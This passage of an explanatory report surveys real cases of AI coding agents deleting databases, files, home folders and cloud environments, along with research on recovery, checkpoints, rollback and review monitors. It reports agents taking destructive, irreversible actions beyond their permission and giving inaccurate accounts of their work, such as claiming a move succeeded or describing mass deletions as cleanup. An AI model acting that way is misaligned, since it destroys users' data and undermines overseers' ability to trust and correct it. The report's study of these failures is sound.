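Wang and colleagues give a higher figure in the abstract, where they state that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the rebuilds. That figure counts a rebuild if even one incident session caused the harm, and it includes results from a second stage. In the first runs, at least one of the five current models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 rebuilds. Another 23 reproduced the harm only with older or weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B, and 16 more did so after the system had adjusted the rebuild, for example by allowing the agent more turns. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions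 on the 63 rebuilds that it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five current models.

Differences between the rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. On average, the situation mattered much more than the choice of model, although the Replit rebuild is an exception.

Confirmation by a simulated user prevented all harm in the sessions that used it. That is encouraging for Replit's approval step, but the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and a hurried owner may be less strict. GPT-5.6-luna also finished only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation.

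### Warnings that name the hazard

To learn why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues chose for each model the 7 to 11 rebuilds in which it had most reliably caused harm, and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. One change was to add a note to every tool output, naming the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit rebuild, the agent was told that the tests drop the production database.

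| Change | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the fact only | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the fact and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Safe way to do the task available, but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| Safe way named in the task | 17% to 60% |

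The neutral note, a control for whether any extra text makes an agent more careful, had almost no effect. The full warning lowered harm for every model.

Repeating the rule helped only a little, which may explain why Lemkin's instructions in capital letters had so little effect. Wang and colleagues went back to 208 harmful sessions and let the same model choose again at the harmful step after a single edit. In 32 of those sessions, though, repeating the rule at least halved the harm.

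In 53 sessions, a warning in either the first or the last tool output halved the harm, so the agent had apparently not recognised the danger. In 42 others, 37 of them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash, harm continued whatever the edit, even with a warning immediately before the step. For these two models in particular, removing the hazard is much safer than warning the agent about it, which favours Replit's separate databases.

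### From a rebuild to SaaStr's database

The controlled comparison is good evidence that a shared database can cause this kind of deletion. It is weaker evidence of how the deletion happened at SaaStr, because Wang and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs and had to choose a mechanism themselves, which was a test run. Lemkin worried about unit tests deleting a database, but neither his posts nor Masad's reply identifies a test run as the cause. The agent said it saw empty query results and then ran a destructive command. If that account is accurate, the rebuild reproduced the shared database but not what led the agent to run the command.

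Lemkin's agent also ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are older than any of the five models in the experiment. Lemkin had talked with it for nine days, arguing about fake data and repeating his warnings, whereas the rebuilt agent starts with only a one-line bug report. A long argument might make an agent more cautious or more erratic, and the experiment does not test which.

The result for an individual incident also depends on who builds the experiment. Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the original reconstructions. The overall rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two versions agreed on whether an incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. The results for individual incidents, including Replit, are therefore less certain than the overall rates.

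Failing to reproduce an incident doesn't show that the agent wasn't at fault, either. Twelve of the 108 cases did not reproduce with any model. Seven of those were destructive actions or cloud operations, and their reports gave the harmful command but little of the session that led up to it.

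## July 2025 to September 2026: agents that deleted files on users' computers

A laptop usually has no history like the one that saved Lemkin's contacts, so a user whose files an agent deletes depends on whatever copies exist elsewhere.

The evidence is also thinner. Most of it comes from users' posts and news articles that repeat them, and the post behind the largest case has since disappeared.

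### Gemini CLI and Anuraag Gupta's files

A few days after the SaaStr deletion, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, lost a folder of coding experiments while using Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line coding agent. According to an article excerpted on Slashdot, he describes himself as a curious product manager, not a developer. He had asked the agent to move the files into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

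Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, sets out what happened next:

1. The agent ran a command to create the folder. The command failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked.
2. It moved the files, one at a time, to the path where the folder should have been.
3. It listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete.

The second step did the damage. The Windows `move` command puts a file into the destination folder if that folder exists, and otherwise gives the file the destination's name. Suppose the files are notes.txt, app.py and prices.csv, and the missing folder is "project". The first move renames notes.txt to "project". The second renames app.py to "project", overwriting the notes. The third does the same with prices.csv, overwriting the program and leaving one file with no extension. AI Incident Database's *Incident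 1178* likewise reports that the moves overwrote all but one of Gupta's files.

One detail of this explanation is uncertain. Windows normally asks before overwriting a file when a person types `move`, but not when a batch script runs the command. The agent's commands must have run without this prompt, or something must have answered it.

The third step could not confirm that the second had worked, because an empty source folder shows only that the files have left it. Checking the destination would have shown whether they had arrived. According to LatestLY, Gupta searched the desktop and the file manager himself, checked the path, and then opened the original folder and found it empty. When he asked Gemini to put the files back, it tried to move them out of the folder that had never existed.

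In its closing message, quoted in a Hacker News thread copied on Frontpage, Gemini blamed a restriction that kept it from searching outside the project directory. If the overwriting explanation is right, the one surviving file must have been outside that directory, which was empty. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this state should attempt a repair. That seems right, because if the agent is wrong about what is on the disk, every further `move` could overwrite something else.

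None of the overwritten files is known to have been recovered. Gupta wrote that he was now ready to pay for Claude, "an AI that doesn't accidentally delete my files". Several people in the thread replied that Claude Code had deleted some of their files.

### Google Antigravity and the D: drive

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around an agent, in November 2025. On November 27, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, it emptied the D: drive of a user known publicly as Tassos M. He was troubleshooting an app whose server needed a restart, Windows Central reports, and had asked the agent to clear the server's cache first. The agent ran this command:

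`rmdir /s /q d:\`

`rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The command should have targeted the cache folder, but `d:\` is the top level of the drive. Nobody has publicly established how the rest of the path went missing. The user had also turned on Turbo mode, and TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent ran the command in that mode without asking him.

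He noticed almost immediately that the drive was empty. Notebookcheck reports that only the folder of his current project survived, possibly because Windows does not delete files that a running program has open. The agent advised him to stop using the drive and try recovery software or a professional. He had already run Recuva, a recovery program for Windows, but it recovered no images, videos or other media, according to Fudzilla (2025).

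Fudzilla also quotes the agent as saying that the files bypassed the Recycle Bin because of the `/q` option. That is wrong, and a user who believed it could lose files. `rmdir` never uses the Recycle Bin, so without `/q` the same command would have asked for confirmation and then deleted the files just as permanently.

This case is better supported than Gupta's. The user published a video, and Google said that it knew of the report and was investigating, although that doesn't confirm the cause. Several articles call him a developer, while OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes a photographer from Greece who does not develop software. Both descriptions could fit a photographer building an app with an agent, and a photographer's drive would hold many images, the files that Recuva failed to find.

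### A home folder on a Mac

In early December 2025 a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped a Mac while tidying the packages in an old project. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the command on his blog on December 9:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

`rm` deletes the items listed after it, `-r` includes the contents of folders, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts and error messages. The first three items look like leftovers from a project, and the fourth is the user's home folder. Docker, which sells tools for isolating programs, explains that the shell replaces `~` with the path of the home folder before the command runs. macOS did not block the command because it ran with the user's own permissions.

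The user seems to have learned the cause by giving the log to Claude afterwards. Campfyre's copy of the post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes Claude's diagnosis, which lists as deleted the desktop, documents, downloads, stored passwords and Claude's own login details. The title slightly overstates the loss, because a command run with an ordinary user's rights leaves the operating system in place. The user was still asking whether the deletion could be reversed, and no recovery is on record.

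This case rests on one anonymous post. Commenters in a Hacker News thread copied on Frontpage did not believe it, partly because the user did not seem to know of `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the option that makes Claude Code stop asking for approval. However, a commenter on Frontpage attributes to the user a remark that this was the first trouble with "yolo mode", a nickname for that option. The command would do what the post describes, but outsiders cannot tell whether an agent ran it on that Mac.

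### Two more home folders in August 2026

The next report came from a Windows user who had asked for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent was probably working in a Unix-style shell, where the folder `C:\Users\harih` is also called `/c/Users/harih`. Opus 5, an Anthropic model, apparently mistook this second name for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` to remove it. The command covers only that user's profile folder, which for most people holds nearly all the files they made themselves, though the user wrote that the agent had deleted the "entire drive".

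The other case that month is better documented, and much of the data was recovered. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, was annoyed that his agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, a stronger Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and clear it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Fable started a second copy of itself to look for dangers in the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched it to Opus 5, then to the older Opus 4.8.

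Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise a dangerous target. The test went roughly like this:

1. Store the path of the home folder in a variable, a named slot for a value.
2. Ask the safeguard whether it is safe to delete the path in that slot. The safeguard correctly reported that it is not.
3. Clean up after the test by deleting the path in the slot.

The cleanup was supposed to remove a scrap folder, but it reused a variable name that still referred to the home folder. The safeguard worked, but the line of code that deleted the files did not use it. Guillemot stopped the process too late to save the home folder, which held 700 GB.

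Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch to a weaker model contributed. This is possible, but nobody has published a rerun with Fable, and programmers also mistakenly reuse variables. Guillemot had earlier rejected a more complicated version of the script. Its extra logic was meant to protect folders that running agents still needed, so it would not have caught this mistake.

He had no daily backup, but he rebuilt most of his data from Git, Nix (a system that reinstalls software from written recipes) and the agent's session logs. These logs can contain the text of files the agent read or wrote, so some lost code can be copied out of them.

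### 614 junctions and 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported losing 48,218 files to Claude Code in less than two minutes. The account comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and the press copied its figures. Those figures come from logs that the developer published, so outsiders can't check them against the computer.

The developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, had software for analysing historical stock option prices. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told Claude Code to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last required a fresh "mirror", the folder of copies used for testing. The project's script for building mirrors, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh an existing one, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old mirror, as TechRadar's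 *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* recounts.

The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions that led to the developer's live files. A junction is a Windows folder that holds nothing itself and sends any program that opens it to another folder. People may use junctions in a mirror to avoid copying large amounts of data that the tests only need to read.

Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`. Deleting the junction itself removes only the link and leaves the live folder intact. But if a program opens `mirror\prices` and deletes the files inside, it empties `live\prices`, because both names lead to the same files. The agent's script did this across the mirror. It removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 were the test copies it was supposed to remove.

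The script had a safeguard, but accounts differ on how it failed to protect the live files. According to Volny, a Czech news site, the Python script avoided symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but did not treat junctions as links. That mistake is plausible because Python's usual test for a link returns "false" for a junction, and Python had no separate test for junctions until version 3.12. According to TechRadar, the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them, so it would have left `mirror\prices` in place and deleted `mirror\prices\2019`.

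The script deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it in time. Asking the developer for approval might not have helped much either, since the developer would have had to read the script and know how Python handles junctions to spot the problem.

The agent found the damage itself and told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* that there is no firm information on how many files were recovered. TechRadar's statement that there was no way to recover the files is too strong. The project's Git history was also lost, which ruled out the usual recovery method, but commenters suggested others and the developer may have tried them.

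### Why the Git history went with the files

Most developers use a program called Git to record versions of their code. Each time a developer commits, Git stores the state of the project's files, which it can later restore. By default, it keeps these versions in a hidden folder named `.git` inside the project folder.

| Part of `.git` | What it holds | After the cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| `objects` | The contents of every stored version, compressed | Deleted |
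| `refs` | The latest commit of each branch | Deleted |
| `logs` | Where each branch pointed earlier | Deleted |
| `index` | A list of the project's files, with a fingerprint of each | Survived, with 7,221 paths |

If the script had deleted only the working files, one command would have restored the recorded ones from `objects`. With `objects` gone, Git could still list thousands of file names, but file contents can't be reconstructed from the fingerprints in the index.

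The surviving files fit the junction explanation. `objects`, `refs` and `logs` are folders, while `index` is a loose file beside them. If the mirror linked to folders and copied loose files, the script would have reached the live `objects` through a junction but deleted only a copy of `index`. The published details don't show whether the mirror was built this way.

A year earlier, in the discussion of Gupta's loss, a commenter had already pointed out that a language model can delete `.git` like any other folder, and advised running the agent as a separate user who may edit only certain files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) likewise distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup. A repository stored beside the files protects them from bad edits but can be deleted along with them.

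When a deletion goes through Git, the history survives. On spikelab, a developer describes a script that ran whenever Claude Code stopped and made an automatic commit while Git's index listed only one file. The previous commit had 876 files, so Git recorded 875 deletions. That earlier commit still held the old files, so their contents were not lost. Noticing the deletion was harder, because the AI-written commit message described it as the removal of archived logs and obsolete files.

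### Where deleted files can still be found

Apart from the coding tool's own checkpoints, the first place to look for lost files is a remote Git copy, such as one on GitHub. The developer in the September case admitted to not using GitHub properly. A remote copy contains only what the developer has committed and pushed, and developers usually tell Git to ignore large data files, passwords and anything a program can generate. In the September case, 48,218 files were lost and Git's index listed 7,221 paths. If that list was complete, an up-to-date remote copy would have restored about 15% of the files, though these probably included the code, which is the hardest part to replace. Some of the other lost files must have been Git's own objects.

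An agent that can push with the developer's login can also damage the remote copy. An ordinary push of a mass deletion does little harm, because the earlier commits remain. A forced push can replace the history, and the hosting service can reject it only if the owner has protected the branch.

Cloud storage is more useful to people who don't program. Services such as OneDrive, Google Drive and Dropbox copy a synchronised folder to their servers. When a file disappears from the computer, they move their copy to an online trash folder, typically for about 30 days on a personal account. This is soft delete, and a delete command on the computer doesn't empty the trash folder. If the computer stops synchronising before it reports the loss, the online files remain. Cloud storage protects only the folders that the user chose to synchronise, which on many computers means the desktop and documents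 but not a second drive or a code folder.

Windows can also keep shadow copies, which are snapshots of a whole drive. After taking one, Windows saves the old contents of a block before anything overwrites it, so it can later show each folder as it was when the snapshot was taken. Deleting files, even 55,550 of them, doesn't delete the snapshot, but an administrator can delete it, and so can an agent running with administrator rights.

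The main difficulty is that a shadow copy must already exist when the files are deleted. Windows makes them when System Protection or a backup program is on, usually for the system drive only, and deletes old ones when the space reserved for them runs out. A user whose D: drive an agent has emptied may well find none. On a Mac, Time Machine keeps hourly snapshots on the internal disk if the user has set it up, but only for about a day, so the owner of the wiped home folder would have needed to act quickly.

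Recovery software is the last resort, and its chances of success depend mostly on the type of drive. Deleting a file from a hard disk marks its space as free but leaves the data there until something overwrites it. A program such as Recuva can therefore often find the data if the user immediately stops using that drive and installs the program on another one. The chances fall if the agent keeps writing files or attempts its own repair.

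A solid-state drive, by contrast, can't overwrite old data in place and has to erase a block first, which is slow. So that the drive can do this in advance, the operating system sends a command called TRIM, which identifies the blocks the deleted file occupied. Many drives then return zeros for those blocks even before erasing them, so recovery software reads zeros instead of the photographs. If Tassos M.'s D: drive was of this type, that would explain Recuva's result. Very small files on Windows are an exception, since the file system stores them inside its own table, which it does not trim.

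A commenter on Tom's Hardware's report about Guillemot recommends shutting the computer down within 10 to 15 seconds and sending the drive to a specialist. The time limit is the commenter's estimate. Cutting the power can stop the drive from erasing data, but the drive may resume erasing when the power returns. Specialists can sometimes read the memory chips directly, but this doesn't work on recent Macs because the data on the chips is encrypted with keys that never leave the processor.

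Recovered files often come back without names or folders. In the September case, the surviving index could help identify them. Git computes a file's fingerprint from its contents, so the developer could compute one for each nameless file and look for it among the 7,221 paths in the index.

Another reader replied to the advice about specialists that he restores from last night's backup, and has had to do so more than once. A nightly copy on an external disk would have limited the loss in every case here to a day's work, as long as the owner unplugged the disk afterwards. An agent with the user's rights can delete files on a connected disk just as it can on the D: drive.

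## Checkpoints and undo functions in coding tools, 2025 and 2026

Coding tools also save their own copies of files, called checkpoints, so that a user can undo an agent's work without Git or a backup disk. These would have helped little in the file losses of 2025 and 2026, because agents deleted most of those files with shell commands or scripts, and checkpoints mainly record changes made with the agent's own editing function.

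### What the tools save

Claude Code has taken checkpoints since September 2025. Each user prompt starts a new one, and the program saves a file's old contents before the agent changes it with its editing tool. The user can type `/rewind`, pick an earlier prompt and restore the code, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program does not track changes made by shell commands such as `rm`, `mv` and `cp`, and it usually misses edits the user makes by hand.

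Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, works in a similar way. Gemini CLI took a different approach, which Google documented in 2025. When the user approves a file edit, the program first saves the whole project folder in a hidden second Git repository, along with the conversation and the pending edit. The user has to switch this feature on.

| Tool | When it saves | Where | What it misses |
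|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt, and before each file edit | On the user's computer, for 30 days by default | Shell commands, most manual edits, databases |
| Cursor | Before the agent's larger changes | On the user's computer, apart from the project's Git history | Manual edits, databases |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved file edit, if switched on | In a hidden folder in the user's home folder | Files outside the project, files that Git ignores, databases |

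Suppose an agent edits a page at 10:00 and deletes `report.csv` with a shell command at 10:05. Gemini CLI's 10:00 checkpoint contains the report because it covers the whole folder, while Claude Code's contains only the page. However, restoring the whole folder also reverts whatever the user changed by hand after 10:00. Gemini CLI's method also wouldn't have protected Anuraag Gupta's files unless an edit had triggered a checkpoint before the agent started moving them.

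An agent that wipes the home folder can also delete the checkpoints kept there, just as a script deleted one developer's Git history in September 2026.

### Rewinding after a dropped table

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to show delivery dates on an online shop's order page. The agent does the following:

1. It edits `orders.py` with its editing tool, so that the page reads a new column.
2. It runs a schema migration, which fails because of an old table called `orders_archive`.
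3. It drops that table from the command line, and the migration then succeeds.

The developer dislikes the new page and rewinds both the code and the conversation to the moment before the request.

| | Before the request | After the agent's work | After rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders.py` | Old version | New version | Old version |
| `orders_archive` | 40,000 rows | Gone | Gone |
| Record of the deletion in the conversation | None | Present | None |

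Claude Code can't restore the table because it never had a copy. The last row makes the loss harder to notice. If the old code fails because the archive is missing, the agent has no record of dropping it and may create an empty table to clear the error. The shop would then run normally with 40,000 rows missing.

Restoring only the code is safer here because the agent's conversation would still show the command that removed the table. The developer could use that record to find the right moment for point-in-time recovery.

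### Reducing destructive commands

Because checkpoints miss so much, toolmakers also try to stop destructive commands from running. Confirmation prompts only work if people read them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may also approve a destructive one.

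Anthropic's alternative is a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. In the company's tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and even at 9% users would still need backups.

Users can also list commands that the tool must always refuse. Such a rule matches the text of a command, so a rule against `rm` might have stopped the command that wiped the Mac home folder, but it would not have stopped the Python script that deleted 48,218 files through junctions.

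OpenAI tried to reduce destructive actions through training. According to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits in place. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the company's test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The test concerns a user's changes to files under development, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would drop a live table.

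### Agents that reverse their own actions

Researchers have paid more attention to how agents carry out tasks than to how their actions can be undone. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, about 6%. They say their collection is not exhaustive, and its focus on agents' memory may leave out some work on cloud systems and databases.

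One system from cloud engineering is STRATUS, which repairs failures in running services. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, split the work among several agents. One detects the failure, another looks for the cause, a third attempts a repair and a fourth reverses the repair if it makes things worse. The system measures "worse" with a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

For a system state s, |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w set how much each counts. A repair then goes as follows:

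1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity, and prevents other agents from making changes.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS puts the action and the earlier state of the affected component on a stack.
3. If the severity at the end is no higher than at the start, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise the undo agent takes the entries off the stack, the latest first, and restores each component.

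Severity may rise during a plan. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a software upgrade raises the severity score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. An upgrade to a faulty version raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to a score of 15.

The reversal relies on Kubernetes, a platform that runs programs across many machines. Administrators declare the state they want, and Kubernetes works towards it. The undo agent can therefore often restore a component by declaring its old state again. After a deletion, there may be no old state to declare, so STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

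On AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo its changes and retry. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, because each new attempt started from the damage left by the last, and 2 when it had only one attempt per problem. On a second benchmark, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 problems, often by restarting programs, which happened to remove the artificial faults. A restart wouldn't repair a bad configuration or a broken machine.

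The severity score detects lost data poorly. A repair that deleted three-year-old invoices might not trigger an alert or make a machine unhealthy, so it could pass the final check. STRATUS relies on its rules to catch such commands before they run, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss some.

### Restoring the conversation and the files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch in the example of the dropped table, at least for files. At every decision the model makes, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (its instructions, conversation and tool results) and its working folder, including deleted files as well as edited ones. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what went wrong. AgentRewind restores the context and folder from that checkpoint and adds the note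 to the context.

In one trial the agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and then build a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken as test material. The agent ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which replaced the broken files with valid ones. It rewound to just before that command, keeping its finished repairs, and ran the tool correctly. An agent that could not rewind recreated broken files by hand, but their contents did not match the originals.

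Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks they had adapted from existing benchmarks, then removed one part of the system at a time.

| What the agent gets back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, it carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files, context and the note | 87.8% |
| Files and the note, but not the earlier context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
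| Context and the note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the agent's context without its files worked less well than not rewinding. The developer whose rewind brought back the conversation but not the table was in the same position, although the tasks involved files, not live databases. The results also support telling a restored agent what happened before the rewind.

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the main tests, a checking program told the agent which requirement it had failed, but a user gets no such message when an agent deletes something without reporting it. AgentRewind also cannot reverse anything outside the working folder, such as a request to another service.

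### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Rewinding cannot reverse a payment, and it can cause a second one. Payment services normally guard against duplicates with a request ID. If the connection fails before a program receives the reply to a payment request, the program resends the request with the same ID, and the service returns the first result without moving more money.

This protection assumes that the retry carries the same ID. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a language model breaks the assumption:

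1. The agent makes up a reference, say A17, and transfers $500 to Bob.
2. A later step crashes, and the tool restores the agent to the checkpoint before the transfer.
3. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it prepares the transfer again and makes up a new reference, say C42.
4. The bank has never seen C42 and sends another $500.

In a test of Claude Code running an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank, all 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. The trials were few and the crash came at the worst moment, so they show that restores can cause duplicate payments but not how often. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause the crash deliberately. A restore can also bring back a used approval. An agent restored to the moment after a manager approved one deletion still had the approval,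 and in both trials it could use it for a different customer when the server did not check whether the approval had already been used.

Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not built, a defence that logs every irreversible action outside the agent and uses a second model to compare new requests with the log.

Duplicates can also occur without a rewind. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) let tools carry out an action but dropped the confirmation, and the software around the model then repeated the call up to three times. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, this plain retry caused duplicate effects in 65.6% of trials. Much of that duplication came from the retry rule rather than the model's judgment, but many agent systems retry this way.

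A more reliable method was to have the servers recognise repeats. The test software computed an ID from the task and the details of the call, so the model never had to invent one. When the servers for all 12 tasks recognised these IDs, duplicates disappeared, and the two commercial models tested recovered in 97% of the trials they could complete without a fault, compared with 33% when only some of the servers recognised the IDs. However, a restored agent that words a payment slightly differently gets a new ID, so the server can miss the repeat, and a user who really wants two identical payments in one task gets only one.

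IDs for single calls also don't help when an operation stops halfway. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step tasks, including a schema migration. Retrying never repaired them, with or without IDs. Checking the state before retrying worked for a cloud deployment but not for the migration, where the interruption had left some tables that weren't listed in the database's migration record.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed

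If some actions can't be undone, a tool could let the others run and stop only at those. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact opposite exists | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A further action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
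| Irreversible | No acceptable repair exists | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The first name is confusing because engineers usually call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a table can meet that definition. An action's class also depends on the environment, since deleting a file is reversible where soft delete is on but may be irreversible on a laptop.

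Zhai and colleagues use the classes to decide how far an agent should go back when a user changes the request midway. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, reverses what it can from there on, and keeps everything before it. For example, if it has booked a hotel, a museum and a restaurant, in that order, and the user now wants a different museum, the agent keeps the hotel but cancels both the museum and the restaurant, even though the restaurant booking didn't conflict with the new request. In tests with simulated tools, this rule produced results about as good as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps.

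Waghmare and Sufi rate 536 real tools on a similar scale, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). A separate class, R3, covers damage that only a person or an outside process can repair. They rate 115 of the tools R4. Sending a message to an outsider counts as R4, since deleting it later doesn't make the recipient forget it.

The ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreed with 75 and moved 67 to a stricter class. In a test of an undo command, Git's usual way of reversing a commit restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge, so the tool's "restorable" label was too generous.

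Finer classes did not reduce the number of prompts either. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, a guard using their classes would have issued 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that prompts before every change.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks any action that it can't undo well enough. For each tool, people first record which other tool reverses it, how confident they are that the reversal works, and how much it loses. Before an action runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of tools that would undo it and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. For example, if one step scores 0.95 and another has a confidence of 0.95 but loses 30% to a cancellation fee, the second step scores 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, and so does the whole sequence. POLAR blocks the action if the sequence scores below 0.80.

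Kang and colleagues tested a gate that blocks hard-to-reverse actions, using six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models did better on the airline tasks, while the stronger ones mostly did worse. On the shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Such a gate also blocks many actions that the customer wants. Kang and colleagues point out that the scores do not measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

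All of these schemes depend on knowing what an agent has changed and where. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that travels with it to every file system, database and web service it touches. A coordinating program could then cancel the task by restoring a snapshot where one exists and running a compensating action where none does. According to the paper, nobody has yet studied rollback across such a mix of systems under one agent. Rollback is harder when agents work side by side, because cancelling one must not undo another's changes. According to Zheng and colleagues, Cursor users have reported that undoing one agent's edits with ordinary checkpoints also reverted those of other agents.

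## December 2025 to March 2026: agents that took down cloud infrastructure

These undo functions don't cover the servers, networks and databases that companies rent from a cloud provider. An agent with a developer's cloud login can delete them with one command, and then only the provider or a separate backup can bring the data back. Two such cases became public early in 2026. Amazon disputes press accounts of the case on its own systems. In the other, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, published a detailed account and blamed himself.

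### The Cost Explorer interruption

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, was interrupted in mid-December 2025. The interruption became news on February 19, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system. Four people familiar with the matter said that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption had lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

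According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The two versions compare as follows:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
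|---|---|---|
| What it affected | A customer-facing AWS system | Cost Explorer only, in one of 39 regions |
| How long it lasted | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| The agent's part | Deleted and recreated the environment | AI involvement was "a coincidence" |
| Cause | An agent with an engineer's permissions and no second approval | An engineer's role with broader permissions than expected |
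| Second incident | An outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI coding tools | Not in AWS |

AWS said in a longer statement to The Decoder that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon also said that no customer had asked about the interruption.

Both versions of the cause could be true. A role with too many permissions explains how a deletion was possible, but not why anyone would delete a live environment in order to change it. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The role would have allowed an engineer to delete the environment too, but an engineer might have picked a less drastic method. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

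TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted the environment. Amazon did say that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If the agent deleted the environment, either an engineer approved it or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask, and neither side has said which. Nobody has reported any lost data or explained how the engineers restored the service.

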